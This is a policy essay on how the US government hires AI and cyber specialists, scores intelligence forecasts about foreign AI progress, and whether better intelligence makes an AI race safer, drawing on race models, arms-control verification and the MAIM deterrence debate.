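Nine months after launching its Cyber Talent Management System, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had hired four people through it, according to Defense One's *Almost No One Has Been Hired Through DHS' Much-Hyped Cyber Talent Program* (2022). Another 17 had accepted jobs and were going through background checks. The article describes the first-year goal both as 150 hires and as 150 offers, but DHS was far short of either. Many applicants wanted entry-level work, and the system had only about 75 such posts. DHS had hired 80 people through the system by April 2023, according to Nextgov/FCW's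 *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023).

| Date | People hired or employed | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 4 | First-year goal of 150 |
| April 2023 | 80 | No target given |
| June 2024 | 189 | Almost 2,000 cyber vacancies |
| Inspector general's later review | Several hundred since 2021 | About 2,000 expected hires |

The June 2024 figures come from testimony by Eric Hysen, the department's chief information officer, reported in Government Executive's *DHS cyber hiring program got off on the wrong foot, CIO says* (2024). DHS had made 345 offers by then, so 55 percent had led to a current employee. The acceptance rate may have been higher, because some of the other candidates may have been waiting for clearances or have joined and left. FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge* reports the inspector general's verdict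 and also lists lower pay than companies offer and complex clearance requirements among the department's problems.

Hysen also said that 94 percent of recruits stayed for two years. But only people who had joined by June 2022 could have completed two years, and DHS had hired no more than four by then. A retention rate of 94 percent requires a group of at least 16. Hysen's figure is probably the share of all recruits who were still at DHS, and most recruits had joined much more recently. That is a good sign, but much weaker evidence than a real two-year rate.

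The system grew once it was running, and 2,000 hires may never have been realistic. But DHS had the kind of freedom that Trump, in NSPM-11, told agencies to use, and it still took seven years to launch the system and several more to hire a few hundred people. An order to use existing authorities is therefore weak evidence that agencies will soon hire the specialists.

Agencies can also hire specialists away from each other. Kiran Ahuja, who ran OPM under Biden, complained that DHS could pay cyber staff more, which put other agencies at a disadvantage. A specialist who moves from the Commerce Department to DHS counts as a hire under the new system but adds no expertise to the government as a whole. An evaluator measuring the government's total gain in expertise would have to subtract such moves.

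The number of applicants is an even poorer guide than the number of offers. In Nextgov/FCW's *ICE — overwhelmed with applicants — leans on cyber talent program* (2025), the acting head of the technology office at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, part of DHS, said the office had more than 60,000 applicants in 2025 and used AI to sort their résumés in three or four days. He also planned to make more use of the cyber talent system. Faster sorting helps, but the office still has to check whether the software chose the right people.

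### Tech Force and the defence department's AI staff

OPM's Tech Force had about 500 of its planned 1,000 recruits at work by mid-November 2026. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) notes that in May the programme had hired roughly 200 people but only 10 had started. An official could have truthfully reported either number. About 60 had started by June. The programme added almost 90 a month between June and November, and would need almost four times that pace to reach 1,000 by the end of the year.

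An Energy Department official blamed slow onboarding, and an official at another agency said veterans' preference made hiring difficult. OPM insists it will reach its goal. Even 500 engineers in a year is far more than DHS hired at first through its cyber talent system, though the two programmes aren't fully comparable because Tech Force serves many agencies and recruits mainly people early in their careers.

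GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the defence department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. GAO told the department to assign responsibility for identifying both, set a timetable and make its staffing plans consistent. The department promised to label AI jobs in its personnel records by September 2026 and to finish related work by March 2027. As of September 2025, it had given GAO no further update, and all three recommendations were still open, though it had addressed part of one. This makes NSPM-11 hard to evaluate, because without a count from before the order, nobody can show how many AI specialists it added.

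In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* examined how the Pentagon ensures that it uses AI responsibly. The office in charge had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). That month, officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out its earlier recommendations on AI. This unusual step suggests the auditors doubted the department would do so unprompted.

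GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2025) assessed five civilian departments against OPM's planning guide, which has five steps: set a direction, analyse the workforce, write an action plan, carry out and monitor the plan, and evaluate and revise it. One of the departments was Commerce, which oversees CAISI. GAO reports that Commerce expects to fix its shortcomings in carrying out and monitoring its plan by February 2029, four years after the audit. CAISI's engineers are a tiny part of the department's workforce, but Commerce will find it hard to compete for them if it plans this slowly.

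These audits cover people who build, protect or oversee the government's own technology. They provide only indirect evidence about analysts who study foreign AI, who may be easier or harder to recruit.

### Standards for intelligence analysis

The main US standards for analysis are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the DNI's office first issued in 2007, after the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. Analysis must be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine standards of "tradecraft", or professional method, one of which is accuracy. Others require analysts to describe how good their sources are, distinguish evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain any change from earlier judgements.

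Suppose an analyst writes that a Chinese laboratory has 100,000 chips. Under the directive, she should explain that she estimated the site's power from satellite pictures of its cooling equipment and assumed which type of chip was inside. She should also consider whether the laboratory shares the site with other customers. If last year's estimate was 40,000, she should say whether the laboratory bought more chips or the analysts changed their method.

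The directive also assigns percentage ranges to terms such as "likely" (55 to 80 percent) and "very likely" (80 to 95 percent). Analysts state their confidence separately, because confidence depends on the quality of the evidence. For example, someone who has examined a coin can say with high confidence that it has a 50 percent chance of landing heads.

Agencies have their own staff check finished reports against these standards. These checks can catch careless work, but they don't show whether a report's conclusions are right, which can depend on luck as well as good reasoning. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would write the directive into law, so that a DNI could no longer weaken it without Congress. In 2025 the committee also proposed training in how to avoid political bias and a yearly survey of intelligence officers about the objectivity of analysis. The survey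 would not measure accuracy, because sincere analysts can still be wrong, but it could reveal pressure from above that a check of finished reports might miss.

### Scoring a forecast

To measure accuracy, an evaluator can compare forecasts with what happened. The usual method is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For events that either happen or don't, it is:

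Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who says 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

Take the forecast "a foreign model will match today's best within twelve months". Nobody can score it in that form, because two honest people could disagree about whether it came true. A usable version might be: "Within twelve months, CAISI will give a publicly released Chinese model a combined score at least as high as that of the best American model on sale today." The analysts would also have to agree on what to do if CAISI published no such score. Since published estimates mostly put Chinese models four to eight months behind, a probability well above 50 percent seems reasonable, though tighter limits on chips could slow Chinese developers.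 Three analysts might give these answers:

| Analyst | Probability | Score if a model matches | Score if none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| B | 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| C | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

Analysts A and B could both write "likely" under the directive. If a Chinese model did catch up, B's score would be five times as bad as A's, so an evaluator who had only the word could not tell how well either analyst had done. Agencies that want to score forecasts need to record each probability as a number, even if the published report uses words.

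The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards honesty. If A believes the chance is 80 percent, she expects a score of 0.16 by saying so, 0.20 by exaggerating to 100 percent, and about 0.22 by hedging at 55 percent.

A single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Even if C's 30 percent was the right judgement, a Chinese model would catch up three times in ten, and C would look wrong. Suppose A and B answer many unrelated questions like this one, and A's 80 percent is the right probability each time. They would need about 40 questions before A's expected lead was twice its standard error, the usual measure of how much chance could shift it. Questions about the same few Chinese laboratories are related, so in practice they would need more. An office could build a record faster by asking smaller questions, such as whether a certain data centre will open by June.

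Evaluators also need a baseline for comparing analysts. If Chinese models had caught up within twelve months every year for several years, someone who knew nothing about AI could get a Brier score of 0.01 by always forecasting a 90 percent chance that they would do so again. Analysts' expertise is most useful on questions where such a simple rule does badly, such as when the pattern will break.

The US intelligence community has tried this kind of scoring. From 2011 to 2015 its research agency, IARPA, ran forecasting tournaments in which teams of volunteers answered questions about world events. Public prediction markets, where people bet on such questions, offer another test. However, the Senate committee's 2027 bill would bar intelligence staff from betting on subjects about which they have secret information. The ban makes sense because an analyst's bets could reveal what she had read.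 It would also cover former staff with clearances for two years after they leave. The bill would still let agencies use such markets in authorised intelligence work.

### How accurate Canadian forecasts were

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) reports one of the few published tests of real intelligence forecasts. Mandel and Barnes compared the probabilities analysts gave in 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. The forecasts were very accurate, with about 94 percent on the right side of 50 percent, and the probabilities accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in outcomes.

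The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they considered probable happened more often than they expected, and events they considered improbable happened less often. They were most underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered most for policy. They may have hedged because they expected more blame for a confident mistake than for a vague success. Mandel and Barnes were able to correct much of the problem by moving the probabilities closer to 0 or 100 percent.

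The result is encouraging, but it may not apply to AI. Many political forecasts are fairly easy because governments usually keep doing what they did last year, whereas AI laboratories release better models every few months. Barnes had also managed the analysts, though the scoring method left him little room to inflate their scores once he and Mandel had decided what the outcomes were.

Senior analysts were better than junior ones at predicting which events would happen, which gives some support to the case for permanent staff. An agency could test the value of borrowed engineers in a similar way by giving two teams of analysts the same 50 questions about foreign laboratories, letting only one team consult an engineer, and comparing their scores a year later. This would measure the engineer's effect on the analysis, but not on decisions.

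### The Soviet bomb

Agencies more often examine their work after something has surprised them. The CIA failed to warn of India's nuclear tests in May 1998, and its director asked a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, to find out why. Jeremiah blamed weak intelligence collection and analysts who assumed that India's new government would behave as an American one would. Such reviews can be thorough, because reviewers may see every document. But they begin with a failure, so they can't show how often the same methods gave the right answer. Reviewers also know what happened, which makes the important clues look more obvious than they were.

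A review is more useful if it identifies whether collection, analysis or attention failed. Collection fails when an agency lacks the information it needs. Analysis fails when the agency has the information but draws the wrong conclusion. Attention fails when somebody reaches the right conclusion but decision-makers don't notice it or don't act on it.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. American analysts had estimated that it would have one by mid-1950 at the earliest and most probably by mid-1953. The CIA repeated those dates in a memorandum of September 20, three weeks after the test. If "at the earliest" meant no more than a 5 percent chance of a bomb before mid-1950, the forecast's Brier score was at least 0.90.

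Collection was the biggest failure. The United States had hardly any sources inside the Soviet programme and did not know how much uranium the Soviets had. Analysts also did not know that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, had given the Soviets much of its design. Counterintelligence officers identified him only around the time of the test. Better counterintelligence could therefore have improved the estimate of Soviet technology.

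The analysis also failed, because with so little evidence the analysts had no good reason to call mid-1950 the earliest *possible* date for a Soviet bomb. They could have said they did not know, or given a much wider range. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leaders of American wartime science, had warned that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. The Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima, so Bush and Conant's general reasoning about science was more accurate than an estimate made with five more years of thin intelligence.

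The government failed to predict the Soviet bomb but found out about it within weeks. Some officials had worried about a surprise and had the Air Force collect radioactive dust from the air. On September 3 a plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up traces of the explosion, and President Truman announced the test on September 23. Training an AI model in secret leaves no equivalent of radioactive dust for another country to collect.

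### DeepSeek

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that did about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and Trump called the model a "wake-up call" for American industry.

Collection can't have failed completely, because DeepSeek had published much of the evidence before the crash. An earlier model had set off a price war among Chinese AI companies in May 2024. In November the company let the public try a preview of R1, and the newsletter ChinaTalk translated an interview with DeepSeek's founder. In December the company released V3, the model on which R1 was built, with a paper on its training. The number and type of chips that DeepSeek owned were much less clear, and secret collection might have helped there.

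Some outsiders also got the analysis right. In a 2025 collection of comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, its researcher Oliver Guest said that people had discussed DeepSeek's importance in open sources months before it became famous. He thought many policymakers still "seemed to be completely caught off guard". If so, the main failure was inattention. But this is one researcher's impression, and he was arguing for more monitoring of foreign AI, which his institute favours.

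Hindsight makes the warnings about DeepSeek look better than they were. In 2024, analysts of Chinese AI were also praising Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and several others. An official who followed every tip would have had a long list of promising companies and little reason to put DeepSeek first. To judge the analysts who warned about DeepSeek, an evaluator would need to know which other companies they had praised and how many of those succeeded.

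After R1 appeared, many investors and commentators also mistook the cost of V3's final training run for the whole cost of the model. They overestimated DeepSeek in January after underestimating it in December. If an official had asked, a specialist who had read the V3 paper could have corrected both errors in an afternoon.

It is unclear whether DeepSeek surprised the intelligence agencies. The CIA may have told the White House about it in the autumn of 2024, in a report that busy officials skimmed during the presidential transition, or it may equally have written nothing. The government should hire specialists if it lacked the analysis, but if it ignored the analysis, it should change how specialists reach the people in charge.

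### What outsiders and Congress can see

Secrecy makes the public record biased as well as incomplete. A missed warning often becomes public because the event does, while an accurate forecast may stay secret for decades. This can make agencies look worse than they are. Officials can also counter that impression selectively by declassifying successes and keeping failures secret. The Senate Intelligence Committee complains that agency heads have not usually told it promptly when they declassify information about sources and methods, and its 2027 bill would require them to.

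The Government Accountability Office can publish audits of hiring, but Intelligence Community Directive 114, issued by the Director of National Intelligence, generally keeps its auditors from reviewing intelligence collection and analysis. This is one reason the public knows more about vacancies at the Department of Homeland Security than about the accuracy of any American forecast about Chinese AI.

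The intelligence committees can see far more. The Senate committee shares the classified annex to its annual bill with the president and the appropriations committees, and any senator may read it under Senate rules. Committee members can also ask agencies for old estimates and compare them with what happened, though few members have technical training.

The committees could do more to measure the effect of these efforts. The Senate committee says it knows of no formal process that ensures a full intelligence assessment reaches the president and Congress before the government approves a major export of AI technology. Its 2027 bill would require such an assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Department granted a licence. The committee would then have a record of what analysts expected and what officials decided, and could check a few years later who had been right. The rule would also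 delay exports by three months, which chipmakers would surely oppose.

Agencies could publish how accurate their forecasts are without revealing classified information. Mandel and Barnes reported the accuracy of more than 1,500 Canadian intelligence forecasts without disclosing what the reports said. The DNI could do the same each year for forecasts on foreign AI, once there were enough of them. Even a poor score would not tell Chinese officials which laboratory the analysts had misjudged.

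## Whether knowing a rival's progress makes an AI race safer

Accurate intelligence on a foreign laboratory helps the government that has it, but it may not make the competition safer for everyone. Officials who learn that a rival is two years behind can let their own developers test a model properly before releasing it, but they may tell those developers to hurry if the gap is only three weeks. The main dangers are an accident that hurts every country, such as a developer losing control of a powerful model, and a war that starts because one government fears another's AI.

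### Two arguments

People who think intelligence makes a race safer rely on five premises:

1. A government that can't see its rival's progress tends to exaggerate it.
2. A government that thinks it is behind takes more risks.
3. Better intelligence corrects the exaggeration, and leaders act on the correction.
4. Early warning of a real advance lets a government respond more carefully than it would after a surprise.
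5. Governments will agree to limit AI only if they can catch cheats, and intelligence can catch enough of them.

The opposing argument has four:

1. Good intelligence will often show that the rivals are close.
2. When they are close, a small sacrifice of safety can decide who wins.
3. Leaders will accept a risk of disaster to avoid losing.
4. No law, agreement or commercial pressure stops them.

Both arguments could be right about different races, or about the same race in different years.

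### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes the fear that followed. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

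American U-2 spy planes photographed parts of the Soviet Union from 1956, but they covered too little of the country to rule out missiles elsewhere. The flights ended in May 1960, when the Soviets shot down one of the planes. That August a Corona spy satellite returned its first film, which showed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961 American agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet missile launchers. The Soviet Union actually had four missiles that year, compared with 40 for the United States.

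This is good evidence that a government can exaggerate what it can't see and that better collection can correct the error, but it is poor evidence that leaders then act on the correction. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, and it built nearly all of them after its officials knew they were ahead. The American build-up after 1961 casts doubt on Emery-Xu and colleagues' suggestion that the Soviets might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing how few missiles they had.

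The correction may also have frightened the Soviets. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, made clear in a speech that the United States was well ahead. Some historians think this public exposure helped persuade Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba the next year.

The American atomic bomb project had followed a similar course. Its founders feared a German bomb. Albert Einstein had urged President Roosevelt to act, but later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission in Europe found documents showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. By then the project had money, staff and a second enemy in Japan, and work continued.

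A country that knows little about a rival can also underestimate it. American analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came. Before Sputnik, American officials also underestimated the Soviet satellite programme, and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority in the American programme. After Sputnik he treated it as urgent, and the United States launched a satellite within four months, after a failed attempt in December. In this case, accurate news about a close rival sped up the race.

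### Fear of falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave when they can watch a rival's progress. It analysed the choices of 338 participants, who played in pairs. Each player repeatedly chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The more often a player chose Unsafe, the higher their own chance of a setback if they won or tied.

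The data did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's prediction that players would be more careful when the maximum risk of a setback was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. The data also did not support their prediction that people's general attitudes to risk would explain their choices.

They then looked for other patterns. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. The estimate also applied only when both players had just chosen Safe.

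The experiment can't show whether hiding the players' positions would have helped, because everyone played with the same information. Players who took risks could also set back only themselves, whereas an AI disaster could hurt both sides. The result about copying is still useful for intelligence agencies. A report that a Chinese laboratory had skipped its safety tests might tempt American companies to skip theirs, even if the laboratory was well behind. A report that it had delayed a model to fix a fault could have the opposite effect.

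Early warning is most clearly useful when a government can do something other than speed up its own AI programme. Suppose analysts expect that in four months a Chinese company will publish a model that is much better at hacking. Hospitals and power companies can use that time to fix their software, and nobody has to train a rival model faster. Warning is more dangerous if the only response officials can think of is to speed up their own programme, as happened after Sputnik.

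### A race without luck

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the best-known mathematical argument that knowing a rival's progress makes an AI race more dangerous. It models a race between teams trying to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down:

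score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. If its safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum µ sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 0.1, the weakest team can overtake the strongest by giving up slightly more than a tenth of its safety. If µ is 10, cutting corners rarely changes the winner. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

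Take two teams, with µ = 2 and e = 1.

**Neither team knows any capability, even its own.** Both choose the same safety, s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth es, so this raises the team's expected payoff by ε × es/µ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(2e), which here is 1, so both teams take every precaution and the risk of disaster is zero.

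**Each team knows only its own capability.** A team now chooses safety equal to half its capability. Strong teams can be careful because they expect to win, while weak teams take more risk. The more capable team always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3, and the risk of disaster is 33 percent.

**If both teams know both capabilities**, the weaker team would drop all its precautions if that let it win, so the leader can stay ahead only by keeping its safety level no higher than the gap in capability between them, up to a maximum of 1. Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities, the risk is 42 percent.

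The table shows how the leader's risk of disaster changes for particular pairs.

| Capabilities | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.7 | 10% | 90% |
| 1.8 and 0.3 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 70% | 50% |
| Average of all pairs | 33% | 42% |

Knowing a rival's progress makes the race safer in the two examples where the teams are far apart. But it raises the average risk, because closely matched pairs are so dangerous and fairly common. The gap between teams is less than 0.5 in about 44 percent of pairs.

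The size of the effect, and even its direction, depends on the numbers put into the model. These figures come from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas:

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When enmity is lower and teams differ less in skill, they are safer if they know each other's capabilities. With five teams, the race is already so dangerous that this knowledge adds less than one percentage point of risk. In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know any team's capabilities, including their own, but no government can arrange this because developers usually have some idea how good their own engineers are. The useful comparison for an intelligence agency is therefore between the last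 two columns.

### Adding luck

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the team with the higher score is certain to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues changed that assumption. They kept two competitors, which they treat as states, and the same trade-off between safety and performance, but let the weaker one win by luck:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The lead is the difference between the two scores, and m is called decisiveness. When m is low, research depends heavily on luck and a small lead helps little. When m is very high, the model behaves like the one without luck.

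The effect is easiest to see when two states know they are exactly equal and enmity is 1. If one state gives up a tiny amount of safety, ε, its chance of winning rises by εm/4. Weighing this gain against the loss, as before, gives a safety level of 2/m, up to a maximum of 1.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Safety each state chooses | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
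| 2 | 55% | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.1 | 90% |

Two equal rivals who know they are equal can therefore be perfectly safe or nearly certain to cause a disaster, depending on the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues averaged the risk across all possible pairs and found that, when decisiveness is high enough, a race is more dangerous if states know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. In their main illustration, this happens once decisiveness (m) passes 6. Below that, knowledge makes the race safer, because weak states that know they are behind stop gambling, which lowers the average risk by more than close rivals raise it by hurrying.

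Decisiveness is hard to measure for AI. Developers can predict fairly well how much a larger training run will improve a model, which suggests that decisiveness is high. But companies have repeatedly overtaken each other without anyone winning for good, which suggests that a small lead matters little. A lead of a few months would be far more dangerous if it let one company automate its research and leave the others behind.

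Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser can cause a disaster. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because neither gets the full benefit of its own care. This fits AI better than assuming only the winner can cause a disaster, since companies behind the frontier also release models.

A large gap doesn't always calm the weaker side, either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, shows that a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival won't deploy a risky technology unless it catches up. When the two sides are highly hostile, a larger gap increases the risk, according to a summary of that work by Emery-Xu and colleagues. An American report that China was hopelessly behind could reassure officials in Washington and, if it leaked, make those in Beijing more reckless.

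### From the models to AI

Testers publish estimates of the gap between released Chinese and American models, so both sides already know roughly how those models compare. Secret intelligence could change behaviour mainly by revealing unreleased models and new methods. The CIA's briefings for American AI companies matter because they give that knowledge to the people who decide how long to test a model before releasing it.

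The most alarming results also assume that leaders consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A government might feel that way about a weapon that could disarm it, but is very unlikely to feel that way about a better coding assistant. Other pressures can also restrain developers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In the model, mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments could all improve outcomes in some circumstances. But in a large enough market, companies raced even when reaching AGI had a negative expected value.

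Both models of information leave out false beliefs about a rival, such as the one behind the missile gap. A team that knows only its own capability still knows the true range of capabilities its rival might have, so its fears are right on average, unlike the Air Force's. In the two-team example without luck, suppose a leader at 1.8 believes that its rival is at 1.7, when the rival is really at 0.3. The leader runs a 90 percent risk of disaster to beat a team that could not have won. Correcting that belief would remove the whole risk, so the models probably understate the value of good intelligence to a government that is prone to panic.

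They also assume that both sides learn the same things at the same time, and that nobody can make an agreement.

### Checking an agreement

Two governments that wanted to slow down might still race because each feared that the other would cheat. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this problem among companies that agree to advance at a fraction, g, of full speed. If one of them secretly goes at full speed and the others take L months to notice, it gains a lead of L × (1 − g) months of full-speed work. At an agreed pace of 60 percent, the cheater gains four months if the others take ten months to notice, and less than one month if they notice within two.

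Detecting serious violations soon is therefore more important than detecting every violation. In the model, companies can benefit from promising in advance to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside them. Governments would find that harder to arrange at a rival's military laboratory, so they would have to rely more on their own agencies.

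There are good precedents for using national intelligence to verify agreements. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 let each side check the other's compliance by "national technical means", chiefly its own satellites and other sensors, and forbade interference with them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own work. The paper suggests that states with weak intelligence agencies could rely on stronger agencies elsewhere, though they would have to trust them.

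*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would leave spying to governments. The reasons given are that a treaty body with its own powerful intelligence service would be unprecedented, and that every government would have reason to watch the others anyway. Even so, according to the paper, governments might fail to detect a secret project.

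*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with an agreement that limited AI research as well as large data centres. Agencies could intercept communications, recruit sources, or follow payments for rented chips and new staff. But Scher cites an estimate that developers could have produced about half the innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could find every group of chips that small.

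Researchers need more compute to find out whether an idea works at full scale, which gives agencies a better chance of noticing the work. Agencies can also watch the researchers themselves, because in Scher's view only thousands or tens of thousands of people could push the frontier forward. Watching people will become less useful as AI does more of the research, because a government can copy an AI researcher without hiring anyone.

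Employees may notice a secret project before foreign spies do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower protection and staff interviews as highly feasible within a year. Scher points to the US financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An engineer in a secret military project would probably want asylum for her family as well as money.

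A formal right to inspect does not guarantee that governments will use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but no country has yet done so. A government that suspects cheating might also have to reveal a secret source to prove it.

The premise that governments can catch enough cheats is therefore fairly strong for an agreement on very large training runs and weak for one on research. Negotiators could allow for this by capping things that agencies can observe, such as chips and power, and by setting the caps low enough that developers could not quickly get round them through better methods alone.

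### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a more aggressive use of intelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and that a state that lost control of it could endanger them all. Its rivals would feel threatened either way, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded, perhaps by hacking a training run to degrade it or by attacking the data centre. Since every state would expect this, none would try to seize a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after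 mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear states don't attack each other because both would be destroyed.

For the threat to work, a rival needs intelligence good enough to recognise a dangerous project in time to stop it, and the state running the project has to believe that the rival will. A government that thinks it can hide its work has little reason to be deterred.

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can observe a rival's AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, and cites the surprise over DeepSeek. He adds that a breakthrough could come faster than agencies can report it, and that work might be spread over many laboratories. Spying could also make matters worse, because a government can use what it learns to catch up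 with a rival as well as to monitor it.

Overestimating a rival's progress is dangerous, and so is underestimating it. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, American officials might mistake this for a rush towards superintelligence and attack. If they missed a new Chinese training method, they might do nothing until it was too late.

An invented example shows how often an alarm could be false. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in any year that a rival is running a dangerous secret project. An agency raises the alarm in 80 percent of years when the project exists and in 10 percent of years when it doesn't. After an alarm, the chance that the project exists is only 30 percent. A second, independent alarm of the same quality would raise it to 77 percent. A government that attacked after one alarm would usually hit something harmless, but it may not have time to wait for a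 second.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question other parts of the proposal. According to Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the three RAND researchers thought neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They saw no obvious threshold for an attack, and feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia. They also argued that the threat of attack gives a state little reason to stop its AI programme, because it loses the programme whether it stops voluntarily or a rival wrecks it.

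Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopted MAIM. That is fair, but adopting MAIM would make bad intelligence more dangerous, because states would be preparing to act on it. Hendrycks and Khoja also say most projections allow months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They think a threat can work without specifying exactly what would trigger it, as the American threat to answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons seems to.

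Their best point is that a government could respond in stages rather than starting with an attack. It could first complain, then demand inspections, then disrupt a small part of a project. This would give the rival chances to explain itself, which would reduce the harm from false alarms, but also chances to protect its data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left.

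States may also sabotage rivals without waiting for a dangerous moment. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND work, begins with a simple game between the United States and China. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does, so both choose it. Possible "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first make the competition even less stable.

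### Living with uncertainty

Some of the critics would rather make a rival's lead less frightening than threaten to destroy it. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while improving their intelligence and protecting their infrastructure. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, none of which would give a country complete control. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

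These plans depend less on accurate intelligence than MAIM does. If analysts overstate China's progress by six months, the United States may spend too much on protecting its power grid, but it won't have bombed a data centre. The plans offer less protection if Mazarr is wrong and one laboratory does make a sudden, decisive advance.

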